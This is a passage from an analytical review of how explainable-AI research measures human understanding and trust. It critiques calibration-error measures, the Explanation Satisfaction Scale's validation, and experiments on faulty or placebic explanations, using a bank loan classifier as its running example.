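The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is 0 when p is 50%. The intercept b is baseline trust, or how much a person believes the AI regardless of the confidence it reports. The slope w is sensitivity, or how strongly a person responds to differences in that confidence. Someone who takes the AI's confidence at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. After each trial, the model adjusts b in proportion to the gap between the outcome and what the person expected, and w in proportion to that gap multiplied by the log-odds of the AI's confidence.

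At the start, participants tended to trust the AI too much. Those with the overconfident AI began with a baseline trust of 0.62, which means they thought it was about 65% likely to be right when it reported 50% confidence. By the end, their baseline trust had fallen to −1.9, which corresponds to a likelihood of 13%. This was much closer to the truth, because this AI was almost always wrong when it reported 50% confidence. For the underconfident AI, baseline trust rose from 0.57 to 2.5. Sensitivity increased in both groups.

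The reversed AI was harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants were right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Their sensitivity ended near zero, so they had stopped believing that high confidence meant a right answer but had not learned that it meant a wrong one.

Here a lower ECE reflects a better mental model, since participants had little to learn except how this AI behaved. However, they learned only when the AI was likely to be right, and nothing about how it reached its answers. They also got feedback after every trial, whereas a loan clerk might wait years for it.

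Computing ECE from yes-or-no choices can also misrepresent what people believe. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. A participant who knows this can expect to score the most points by judging every such answer correct. The calibration error is then the difference between 100% and 70%, or 0.30, even though the participant's belief is exactly right. This matters little in Li and Steyvers's experiment, because their AIs' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal participant could score 97%, but it could matter a lot for a real loan classifier.

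### Trust ratings and experienced performance

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic system but gave participants much less to learn from. In this preregistered experiment, 418 people in the UK each evaluated 15 predictions by an AI that classifies skin lesions as melanomas or harmless moles. For each prediction, they saw a picture of the lesion, a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. They rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy from 0 to 100.

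The study measured how far people's ratings were from benchmarks such as the share of their 15 predictions that were right. This is not ECE, but with that benchmark it is close to an ECE with only one bin, so it can't show whether people trusted the right predictions more than the wrong ones.

Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved with experience. But participants never learned which predictions were right, so they probably could not have learned the AI's accuracy from experience. The evidence is also indirect, because the researchers could not get a reliable statistical model of calibration over time and relied instead on changes in the trust ratings.

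Participants also received different introductions to the system. Some saw confident or unconfident example predictions, while another group learned that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could greatly change the prediction. On average across the benchmarks, these differences explained only about 3% of the variation in how well calibrated the case-by-case ratings were. The set of 15 cases a participant happened to see explained about 31% of the variation for trust and 33% for estimated accuracy.

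This result comes at least partly from the measure. Someone who gives every prediction a rating of 70% will look better calibrated with a set in which 70% of the predictions are right than with one in which 90% are. Ventura and colleagues take the result as a sign that people picked up on the quality of the predictions, but the set explained only 6% to 7% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

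The three ratings were also strongly correlated, with coefficients between 0.87 and 0.93. Participants gave almost the same number when they rated their trust in a prediction as when they estimated its accuracy. They were also confident that they understood the system. Ventura and colleagues recorded an average perceived understanding of 5.65 on a seven-point scale before the 15 cases and 5.62 afterwards.

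### Better calibration on one's own judgments

An AI can also change people's ECE when they aren't rating the AI. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) asked 300 novices for the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. The ECE in this study therefore measures how closely people's probabilities matched how often the cells were blasts.

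Participants first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each one instead. Finally they judged 180 cells with neither feedback nor AI. The researchers told everyone that the AI was about 94% accurate, but showed its predictions in three ways:

- One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system.
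- Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which matched the AI's accuracy and were mostly close to 0% or 100%.
- The third saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast".

Between the first and last phases, calibration improved only in the group that saw the original probabilities, which misrepresented the AI's reliability. Average ECE fell from 0.206 to 0.159 in that group. It barely changed in the other two, from 0.208 to 0.216 with recalibrated probabilities and from 0.214 to 0.215 with categories.

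People's accuracy started at around 67% to 70% and rose by about three or four percentage points in all three groups, so what they learned about the cells can't explain why only one group's ECE fell. That group, which had seen the cautious AI, changed how it used the probability scale. At the start, almost half of all answers were at most 10% or at least 90%. That share fell below 40% in the cautious-AI group and hardly changed in the others.

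Hegeman and colleagues also checked whether the group had learned which cells they should be less certain about. They fitted a curve to each person's judgments in each phase to correct any general tendency to be too certain. This correction would undo the change if people had moved all their answers towards 50%, but if they had learned which cells were difficult, their corrected judgments would separate the cells better than before. The corrected judgments improved very slightly, but about equally in all three groups. This analysis was exploratory and did not include a significance test, though it fits the results for accuracy and discrimination.

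The improvement therefore looks like a general shift towards less extreme answers. Participants may have learned that they were worse at the task than they had thought, or they may have copied the AI's cautious style without learning anything about themselves. Either would move all their answers towards the middle, so the data can't distinguish between them. The experiment also didn't test what participants had learned about the AI.

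*As Confidence Aligns* makes copying more plausible. Its 270 participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year and stated their confidence in each prediction. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 in which they saw an AI's prediction and confidence after giving their own, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%.

During the second stage, participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's. Part of this shift remained in the third stage, when the AI was no longer present. The shift occurred even when participants only watched the AI make decisions, though feedback on their own accuracy weakened it. Their accuracy stayed at about 64%. The experiment had no group that went through all three stages without an AI, so practice might account for some of the change.

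Copying the AI's confidence can improve or worsen a person's ECE, depending on how confident they were to begin with. Suppose two people are each right 64% of the time, but one always reports 95% confidence and the other 65%. If both switch to the AI's 80%, the first person's ECE falls from 0.31 to 0.16 and the second person's rises from 0.01 to 0.16, though neither has learned anything about incomes or the AI. In the experiment, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident in the second stage but still less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence made their calibration worse.

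Calibration on one's own judgments still matters for decisions, though it reflects knowledge of one's own limits rather than of the AI. In one version of the experiment, the system adopted either the person's prediction or the AI's, whichever had the higher confidence. Participants with a higher ECE tended to have less accurate joint decisions (a correlation of −0.43). This makes sense because an overconfident person will often overrule a better prediction.

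### From the model's calibration to people's decisions

We might expect the bank's clerks to rely on the classifier more sensibly if the bank recalibrated it. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea in a very similar setting in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* They asked 175 people to act as loan officers. For each of 20 loans, they rated how likely they were to approve it, saw a model's estimate of the chance of repayment, and could change their rating. They then found out whether the borrower had repaid. Another 150 people saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity.

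Recalibration reduced the model's ECE from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans and from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain, with almost no change in accuracy. It did not detectably change how much people said they trusted the model, and their decisions did not follow the recalibrated probabilities noticeably more closely than the original ones.

Participants would have struggled to notice the improvement, because an average error of 0.089 over 20 forecasts amounts to fewer than two outcomes. Each version also had only 30 or 35 participants, so the study could have missed a small effect. But when the outcomes were random and unrelated to the predictions, participants gave the lowest trust ratings, and their decisions followed the predictions less closely than in the best-performing version.

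That version deliberately exaggerated the calibrated probabilities. Nizri and colleagues based it on prospect theory, which holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Their formula displays a calibrated 80% as about 94%. In both tasks, participants' decisions followed the exaggerated numbers more closely than the plain calibrated ones, but this doesn't mean that participants knew when to follow a prediction.

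In contrast, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report a large effect of what they call calibration. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, saw a simulated AI's suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles. The label fitted the suggestion on eight of the 20 puzzles, with high confidence for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and was reversed on seven. Seeing the AI's suggestion raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted, but by only 2 points when it was reversed.

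These results are compatible because the two studies changed different things. ECE measures calibration across many suggestions, so it can't show whether a single suggestion is well or badly calibrated. When a perfectly calibrated AI reports 30% confidence, it should be right three times in ten, but Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those right answers as miscalibrated. They varied something closer to discrimination. Nizri and colleagues' recalibration method changes the probabilities but never reverses their order, so it leaves discrimination almost unchanged. People seem to benefit when confidence helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, and modest errors in the exact percentages seem to matter less.

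Neither study shows that people's reliance on an AI reveals how well they understand it. In the puzzle experiment, every participant saw both kinds of label from the same AI, mixed together. They did much better on some puzzles because the labels were more helpful, not because they understood the AI better at those moments.

### When a lower ECE reflects a better mental model

Suppose the bank's clerks were rating whether the classifier's decisions were right, and their ECE fell from 0.10 to 0 after they got the new screen. The clerks may have learned where the classifier goes wrong, but the drop could also have more mundane causes.

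The mix of applications may have changed, which can lower ECE without any change in what the clerks believe. The bank can rule this out by using test cases of the same difficulty before and after.

If the new screen displays the classifier's confidence, the clerks may be repeating it. A clerk who does this for every decision will have the same ECE as the classifier. This could be a sensible way to work, but her ECE would be weak evidence of what she knows. The bank should also test the clerks on new cases with the confidence hidden.

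The clerks may instead have become more cautious in general, like the students in Oskamp's experiment who received feedback on their calibration. Reporting AUC as well would help here, since lowering every rating by the same amount leaves AUC unchanged. The bank could also apply Hegeman and colleagues' correction and see whether any improvement remains.

The evidence would be stronger if the clerks' confidence changed differently for different types of case. For example, they might become more confident in decisions about salaried applicants and less confident in those about the self-employed, in line with the classifier's accuracy for each group. A general increase in caution would not produce that pattern, but knowledge of lending might, because loans to self-employed people may be hard for anyone to judge.

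To separate clerks' understanding of the classifier from their knowledge of lending, the bank could use an idea from Li and Steyvers and randomly assign clerks to practise with one of two classifiers that have different weaknesses. One might do badly with self-employed applicants and the other with young ones. If each group learned to doubt its own classifier where it tends to fail, on new cases and with no confidence display, lending knowledge could not explain the difference between the groups. It would then be reasonable to say that the clerks' mental models had improved, at least about where the classifier fails.

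The bank should be equally careful about an ECE that stays the same or rises. User A, who said 80% about every decision, had an ECE of 0. If he learned to spot the classifier's mistakes and rated its decisions the way User B does, his ECE would rise to 0.14.

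## How satisfaction scales were built and how they perform in psychometric tests

The bank's clerks also gave higher explanation-satisfaction scores after they got the new screen. What the bank can conclude from those scores depends on the questions in the questionnaire and how well it has been tested.

### What the Explanation Satisfaction Scale asks

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, published the scale as eight statements. Users rate each one from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), so totals run from 8 to 40. The statements cover whether the explanation:

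- gave the user an understanding of how the system works
- was satisfying
- had enough detail
- seemed complete
- taught the user how to operate the system
- served the user's goals
- conveyed how accurate the system is
- helped the user judge when to trust the system and when not to.

A clerk can agree strongly with all eight statements without demonstrating any of these things. If she agrees that the screen conveys how accurate the classifier is, a researcher could ask her for the figure, but the scale includes no such question.

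Hoffman and colleagues defined satisfaction by what users feel they understand. They warned in *Measures for explainable AI* that people may say they are satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. Both papers treat mental models as something to measure separately, with other methods.

In their 2018 paper, Hoffman and colleagues hypothesised that good and satisfying explanations help users develop good mental models, which in turn lead to better performance and appropriate trust. By 2023 they were calling this account deficient as a psychological model. Researchers who treat satisfaction as evidence of understanding are therefore assuming that this hypothesis is true.

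Researchers also use several versions of the scale. The 2023 paper lists only seven statements, without the one about trust. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) uses all eight with slightly different wording, while *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) describes a scale of eight statements but lists seven. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* uses five and analyses each separately. It omits the statements about operating the system and about its accuracy because they did not suit the experiment. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) has a similar list that focuses more narrowly on the feeling of satisfaction. Totals from these versions aren't directly comparable, and evidence that supports one version may not apply to another.

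### What the expert panel judged

To build the scale, Hoffman and colleagues wrote nine statements based on psychological research about explanation. They showed the statements to people at a meeting of XAI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Thirty-five people, including 15 self-described computer scientists and three self-described psychologists, rated each statement as essential for measuring explanation satisfaction, useful but not essential, or not necessary.

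Hoffman and colleagues summarised the answers with the content validity ratio, which Lawshe proposed in 1975. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, give the formula as:

CVR = (n_e − N/2) / (N/2)

N is the number of raters, and n_e is the number who call the statement essential. The ratio is 1 if all raters do, 0 if half do, and −1 if none do.

But Hoffman and colleagues counted "useful" answers as well as "essential" ones, which makes a high ratio much easier to get. Suppose 10 of the 35 raters call a statement essential, 18 call it useful and 7 call it unnecessary. Lawshe's ratio would be −0.43, while counting both favourable answers gives 0.60. Raters who answered at random would choose one of those two answers two-thirds of the time, for an average ratio of 0.33.

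Hoffman and colleagues reported averages not far above that: 0.43 for raters with doctorates, 0.43 for those who called themselves researchers, 0.57 for others and 0.60 for computer scientists. Two of the four averages fall below the critical value of 0.50, which they cite from Ayre and Scally, but they argue that the results show reasonably high agreement given the size of the panel.

Ayre and Scally's critical value depends on the number of raters. It is 0.500 for a panel of 16 but only 0.314 for a panel of 35, where 23 people must call a statement essential. Hoffman and colleagues' threshold of 0.50 was therefore too strict for the whole panel. Their method was also too lenient, because they applied the threshold to averages when the critical value is meant for individual statements. The published averages don't show how many of the eight statements the panel thought essential.

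Even a perfect ratio would have shown only that the panel considered the statements suitable for measuring satisfaction. Hoffman and colleagues did not ask the panel whether the statements were suitable for measuring understanding.

The panel did lead to one change. Hoffman and colleagues dropped a statement that the explanation contained irrelevant details, because it confused many raters. It was the only statement a satisfied user would disagree with. Without it, people who tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire will look satisfied.

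### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

Hoffman and colleagues also reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 and called the scale's internal consistency excellent. Internal consistency is the degree to which people's answers to the different statements go together. For a scale with k statements, alpha is:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score)

If people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, total scores vary much more than they would if the answers were unrelated, and alpha is close to 1. If the answers are unrelated, alpha is about 0.

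The reported figures are hard to reconcile. The paper gives an average correlation of 0.71 between statements and an alpha of 0.86, but eight statements with that average correlation and similar variances would have an alpha of about 0.95. An alpha of 0.86 implies an average correlation of about 0.43. It is also unclear whose answers were used to calculate alpha. The paper gives alpha together with the panel's results, so the figure may describe how consistently experts rated the statements' importance, not how consistently users rated an explanation.

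A high alpha from users would be better, but it still wouldn't show that the scale measures understanding. Suppose the bank's new screen wrongly describes the classifier as relying mostly on income. Clerks who find the screen convincing will tend to agree with all eight statements, and those who find it confusing will tend to disagree with them all. Alpha will be high, even though the satisfied clerks are the ones who have learned something false.

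Researchers can also raise alpha by adding more statements of the same kind. With an average correlation of 0.43 between statements, alpha is 0.75 for four statements, 0.86 for eight and 0.92 for sixteen. The longer scale measures the same thing more precisely. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, the five ratings had correlations of 0.65 to 0.83 with one another, but no more than 0.24 with how well people predicted the AI's decisions.

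### Eight volunteers and a misplaced decimal point

Hoffman and colleagues next tested whether the scale distinguished good explanations from bad ones. The topics were how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how mobile phones find directions. A small group of experts wrote good explanations, and the researchers wrote bad ones that were sparse, with irrelevant details and some false statements. Eight students and junior researchers from Hoffman's institute rated them.

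The good explanations got an average score of 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large, about 1.5 standard deviations, but with only eight people it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (the paper reports p < 0.08).

That p value doesn't match the F value beside it. F compares the variation between conditions with the variation expected by chance. The paper reports an F of 0.455, with 1 and 6 degrees of freedom, which would give a p value of about 0.53, or no sign of a difference. An F of 4.55 would give a p value of about 0.077, so the most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point.

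The score of 42.75 is also impossible on the published scale, which has a maximum of 40. The volunteers may have rated all nine original statements, which would make the maximum 45, but the paper describes the test as using the version that resulted from the panel's review.

The bad explanations scored above the neutral point on either version of the scale (24 for eight statements, 27 for nine), so the average volunteer was mildly satisfied with explanations that the researchers had made bad on purpose. Individual scores for these explanations varied a lot (standard deviation 11.46, compared with 3.40 for the good ones), so some volunteers were probably quite dissatisfied.

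We also can't tell why the volunteers rated the bad explanations lower. Those explanations were less detailed, less relevant and less accurate, so volunteers could have marked them down without noticing any false statements.

Hoffman and colleagues call this a test of discriminant validity, but that would normally have required comparing the scale with a second questionnaire, such as one about trust. Comparing good explanations with bad ones tests what psychologists usually call known-groups validity. Passing this test shows that a scale can detect a large difference in quality, but a scale that measured only how much people liked the writing could also pass.

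The 2018 paper concludes that these results show the scale is valid, and others have repeated that claim. In *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024) say the satisfaction scale was tested for content, construct and discriminant validity. But *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes it as widely used and not psychometrically validated.

The second judgment seems closer to the truth, though it is blunt, since Hoffman and colleagues did collect some evidence. Their 2018 tests involved a lenient count of expert opinion, an alpha of uncertain origin and eight people from one institute. The researchers did not compare the scale with another one or check what anyone had understood. This evidence is a reasonable start for a new questionnaire, but weak support for one that so many researchers now rely on.

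### When satisfaction, understanding and trust merge

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) did test whether people's satisfaction ratings are distinct from their other ratings, though with different questions from Hoffman and colleagues'. For each of several product reviews, 166 participants compared two explanations of why an AI had classified the review as real or fake. One was a short text by a large language model, which might point out, for example, that the reviewer had contradicted themselves. The other highlighted the words in the review that had influenced the AI.

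Participants said which explanation was better, and by how much, on questions about satisfaction, understandability, trust, support for decisions, persuasiveness and mental effort. The study collected 996 sets of ratings.

Naveed and colleagues ran a confirmatory factor analysis on these. This method assumes that the answers to each group of questions reflect one underlying factor, such as satisfaction, and estimates how strongly the factors correlate. All six groups met the usual standards for internal consistency, with alphas between 0.71 and 0.88. But the factors for satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, and trust correlated at 0.95 with satisfaction and 0.97 with understandability.

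One common rule is that a factor should have more in common with its own questions than with any other factor. Researchers check this by averaging the share of variation in each question that its factor explains, then comparing the square root of that average with the factor's correlations with other factors. The square root was 0.87 for satisfaction and 0.84 for understandability. The two factors correlated at 0.99, so they clearly fail this test, and the raters did not separate them.

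The 0.99 correlation between satisfaction and understandability is an estimate with random error in the answers removed. Judging by the two scales' alphas, the raw scores would correlate at about 0.86, which is still high enough that reporting both adds little.

Naveed and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a halo effect, in which someone's overall impression influences all their separate ratings. A participant who liked the written explanation might have rated it clearer, more trustworthy and more useful without thinking much about each question.

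The design may have made the overlap worse. Every question asked which of the same two explanations was better, which makes it easy to pick a favourite and choose it every time. People may also have really found the written explanations better in all these ways. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need explanations that are good in one way and bad in another, such as a confusing one that is accurate and a clear one that is wrong.

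People can keep some of these ratings apart in other settings. In Rehman's survey, where respondents rated a single AI system, the ratio used to check whether understanding and trust were distinct was 0.64, lower than the 0.97 that Naveed and colleagues found. The fake-review result therefore doesn't prove that Hoffman and colleagues' scale has the same problem, but it is a good reason to check.

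Under Hoffman and colleagues' definition, satisfaction should overlap heavily with perceived understanding. The overlap with trust is more of a problem, because if the bank's clerks gave answers like these, a rise in their satisfaction scores could mean that they felt they understood the classifier better or just that they trusted it more.

The study also shows that people can rate explanations highly without evidence that they are accurate. Participants strongly preferred the written explanations, by 1.27 standard deviations for satisfaction and 1.29 for understandability. But Naveed and colleagues did not test whether these explanations matched the classifier's reasons, and they acknowledge that explanations can be persuasive but misleading. The highlighted words came from a method that traces the classifier's output back to individual words, and participants often found them arbitrary.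 Contradictions and generic praise are sensible reasons to doubt a review, so an explanation that mentions them can satisfy people even if the classifier ignored them.

*Beyond Satisfaction* cites a review which found that satisfaction ratings are more useful when they come from experts, because lay people's satisfaction may not reflect the quality of an explanation. This makes sense when the experts know the system well enough to notice a mistake, but the people who most need an explanation usually can't check it.

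### What later scales were checked against

Wijekoon and colleagues built their XAI Experience Quality (XEQ) Scale for systems that give people several explanations, for example in a conversation with a chatbot. They began with 33 statements from existing questionnaires, including all eight from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, and wrote seven more about interaction. They then merged similar statements, had 13 XAI experts rate the rest for relevance, and kept 18.

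They tested these on 238 people, far more than Hoffman and colleagues had. Each person saw either a good or a deliberately poor version of an assistant that recommended university courses or dealt with welfare applications. Alpha was 0.96. When 35 participants answered again four weeks later, their two scores correlated at 0.76, so the results were fairly stable.

The good versions scored about 71 out of 90 on average. The poor ones scored about 58, again above the neutral point, which is 54 on this scale. Wijekoon and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict from a person's 18 answers which version they had seen. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the scale can detect a difference between groups, but it is hard to tell from one person's answers which version they saw.

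Like Hoffman and colleagues, they describe this as discriminant validity. They acknowledge that scale developers would normally also give participants existing questionnaires, but explain that no earlier scale measured the quality of a whole XAI experience. They did not test what participants had understood either.

The 18 statements in the XEQ scale are supposed to cover learning, usefulness, fulfilment and engagement, but the answers mostly reflected a single factor. The statement about whether the experience had improved the person's understanding of how the AI works had the weakest correlation with the total score, at 0.62. The strongest, at 0.85, was for the statement about whether the experience had met all of the person's needs for explanation. A high XEQ score therefore seems to indicate a good experience more than even a perceived gain in understanding.

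The System Causability Scale, which Holzinger and colleagues published in 2020, also collects users' opinions, using ten statements in the format of a popular usability questionnaire. Its name suggests something closer to a measure of understanding, since "causability" refers to how well an explanation helps a user understand the causes of an output. *Measures for explainable AI* argues that the statements mix the quality of the explanation with the user's satisfaction. Wijekoon and colleagues note that the scale was validated only in one small pilot study in medicine.

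Some newer questionnaires have much better statistical support. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) used factor analysis on answers from 1,440 people to develop a scale for how understandable the features in a table of data are. For the bank, these would be columns such as "debt-to-income ratio". The scale is useful because clerks will struggle with any explanation that mentions a feature they don't understand. But a clerk could understand every column and still not know how the classifier uses them.

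Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach give the clearest statement of what a self-report scale can't do in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*. They developed one scale for how transparent a technology seems to users and another for how transparent users want it to be. Each has ten statements about matters such as how the product works, what data it uses and what it will do next. Hein and colleagues write that the scales do not show whether users have an accurate mental model, and that researchers need other methods, such as knowledge questions, to find out.

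Measuring what users want also addresses a weakness in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Hein and colleagues point out that people do not always want a complete explanation, yet explanations that seem complete score higher on the scale. A clerk who only needs to know which applications to double-check might be satisfied with a short explanation that she rates as incomplete.

They also compared TechTra with more outside measures than were used for the other scales. In one study, 73 people talked to a humanoid robot and then filled in several questionnaires. Perceived transparency correlated at about 0.6 with ratings of how explainable and predictable the robot seemed, from a separate scale for robots. It correlated at only 0.27 with how attractive people found the robot, and did not correlate significantly with their mood. This is better evidence of discriminant validity than Hoffman and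 colleagues offered, because it suggests that people weren't just reporting how much they had enjoyed themselves. Still, all of these comparisons were with other self-reports.

The same study tested whether explanations affect scores on the scale. The robot guessed each person's age and identified a plant they held up, and for some participants it also explained how it had done this. These participants rated its transparency at 4.69 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.96 for the others, and one of them remarked that it had "precisely explained how he managed to do so". In fact, a hidden operator was controlling the robot, and its guess at each person's age was the age they had entered in a questionnaire plus one year.

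## Experiments that compare satisfaction with tested understanding

The developers of these scales mostly compared people's ratings with other ratings. To find out whether satisfied users understand a system better, researchers also have to test what the same people know about it. A few experiments have measured both satisfaction and understanding, and some of them used explanations that the researchers had deliberately made inaccurate or uninformative.

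### Ratings of faulty explanations

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports the most tightly controlled of these experiments. Its 200 participants saw jagged curves, like share prices on a chart, and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. The class depended on a short stretch, 15% of the curve's length, which had an extra peak in class A and an extra valley in class B. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, which made the decisive stretch hard to find by eye.

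A heatmap on each curve highlighted the part that had supposedly determined the AI's decision. It did not show which class the AI had chosen, so participants had to work out that a peak under the highlighted area meant A and a valley meant B. They practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted its answers for another 20 without feedback, a kind of test researchers call forward simulation.

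The experiment used no real AI. The researchers generated the curves, classes and heatmaps themselves, which let them control how accurate the heatmaps were. One group saw heatmaps in the right place. For the other groups, the researchers moved the heatmaps sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the decisive stretch of the curve.

| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy in the test | Standard deviation | Described the AI's rule correctly |
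|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Guessing would give an average of 0.5. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even fully correct heatmaps helped only some people. With them, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others scored close to chance. In the two groups with the worst heatmaps, nobody got more than 15 right.

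After the test, participants rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. So did 40% of the group at 70% correctness and 37% of the group at 55% correctness, although both groups had predicted the AI's decisions barely better than a coin toss.

The ratings were a poor guide to how much people understood. If nearly 40% of people claim to understand a system when they have learned next to nothing about it, a bank can't conclude that any of its clerks understand the classifier just because 40% of them say they do. The ratings did move in the right direction, and a researcher comparing only the best and worst heatmaps could have used them to pick the better one.

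Overall, the ratings also correlated only weakly with individuals' accuracy, so they were a poor guide to who had understood. The correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43 in the group with fully correct heatmaps, and most were close to zero in the other groups. The researchers suggest that ratings may be informative only when explanations are correct. This is plausible, because people with good heatmaps could notice during practice that their predictions kept proving correct.

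However, the weak correlations could also be due to the test, because no rating can correlate strongly with scores that vary mostly by luck. A test of twenty questions with two possible answers each is noisy, especially when most people are guessing. If everyone in the 55% group had the same 52.5% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.11, close to the 0.125 that the researchers observed. By a standard formula (Kuder–Richardson 21), only about a fifth of the variation in that group's scores reflected real differences between people. The share was about 30% in the 70% group, two-thirds in the 85% group and 85% in the 100% group.

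Noise explains the results less well in the 85% group, where most of the correlations were also near zero. But with about 50 people per group, each correlation has a margin of error of nearly ±0.3, so the contrast between the groups may be partly due to chance. I would therefore treat the link between correct explanations and informative ratings as a hypothesis to test in another experiment.

 The finding that many people claimed to understand when they did not is firmer, because it doesn't depend on these correlations.

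Measured understanding also depends on the test. Among people given fully correct heatmaps, only 12 of the 23 most accurate predictors could describe the AI's rule afterwards. Nine described something else, such as the curve's overall trend, and two reported no pattern. These 11 people may have learned to use the heatmap without grasping the rule, or they may have found the rule hard to put into words. In the 85% group, nine of the 17 people who described the rule correctly got fewer than 16 predictions right. A satisfaction rating could therefore match the results of one test but not the other.

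### Explanations without information

In 1978, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz found that people would accept a fairly empty excuse for a small inconvenience. They introduced the idea of placebic information, and XAI researchers now call a text a "placebic explanation" if it looks like an explanation but conveys nothing new about the system.

*Beyond Satisfaction* reports an experiment in which 189 people in the United States learned to choose the best age to start claiming Social Security, the public pension. Each scenario gave details such as a person's benefit amount, lifespan and marital status. Participants had 10 practice scenarios and then 10 test scenarios, and after each one they saw the best ages and their errors. During practice, one group also got informative explanations from an "AI agent", one got placebic explanations, and one got none. The best ages came from an online calculator,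 and the researchers wrote the explanations.

For a single person with a long life ahead, the placebic explanation only restated the answer, saying that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The informative explanation gave a reason that participants could apply to the next scenario, which was that people with long lifespans should file later to increase their monthly payments.

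In the test, the informative group was wrong by an average of 2.52 years per choice, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. The difference between the informative and placebic groups was significant, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the agent. An equivalence test indicated that their average satisfaction scores differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale, although this result was barely significant (p = 0.048).

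This is good evidence that satisfaction scores can fail to reflect a difference in what people learn. However, the evidence that informative explanations were better than placebic ones is stronger than the evidence that they were better than none. The informative group did not make significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations (p = 0.073). It did earn significantly higher bonuses, which depended on the same choices but treated all errors of four years or more alike.

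The equivalence also held for only one of three ratings, satisfaction with the agent. Two of the three statements in that rating were about enjoying the agent or working with it, so it is not very surprising that the content of the explanations made little difference. In a separate rating, people judged whether the explanations had helped them understand the scenarios and prepare for future ones. The informative group's average was about 0.3 standard deviations higher on this rating, but the data were insufficient to establish either a difference or equivalence.

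People who made smaller errors also tended to give that rating a higher score (correlation −0.32). The correlation with errors was −0.39 for ratings of the practice section, but only −0.07 for satisfaction with the agent. Participants gave all these ratings after the test, which had shown them their error and bonus for every choice, so they may have judged the explanations by their own results.

The test mainly measured how well people had learned to plan for retirement. The agent always gave the best answers, so a pensions adviser could have got full marks without knowing anything about the agent, and nobody had to learn where it failed.

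### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often feel they understand things they can't explain, and this isn't specific to AI. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower than at first.

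The overestimate was larger for causal mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures. One reason may be that people find it much harder to tell when an explanation of a mechanism is complete than whether they can name a capital city. People who can name a device's main parts may also mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. A clerk could easily make the same mistake after seeing an explanation screen that lists the classifier's main factors.

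In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in a setting close to the bank's. Participants played private lenders on a website where an AI predicted each applicant's risk of default from seven facts. The website explained the predictions with SHAP, a widely used method that divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the facts about the applicant. For example, the average predicted risk was 32%, and having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Red or blue shading showed which facts raised or lowered the risk.

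Forty participants worked with a moderator watching by video, and another 107 worked alone online. They rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers explained that 1 meant knowing which facts the AI uses, 4 meant understanding their relative importance, and 7 meant also understanding the exact effects and how they interact.

| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
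|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
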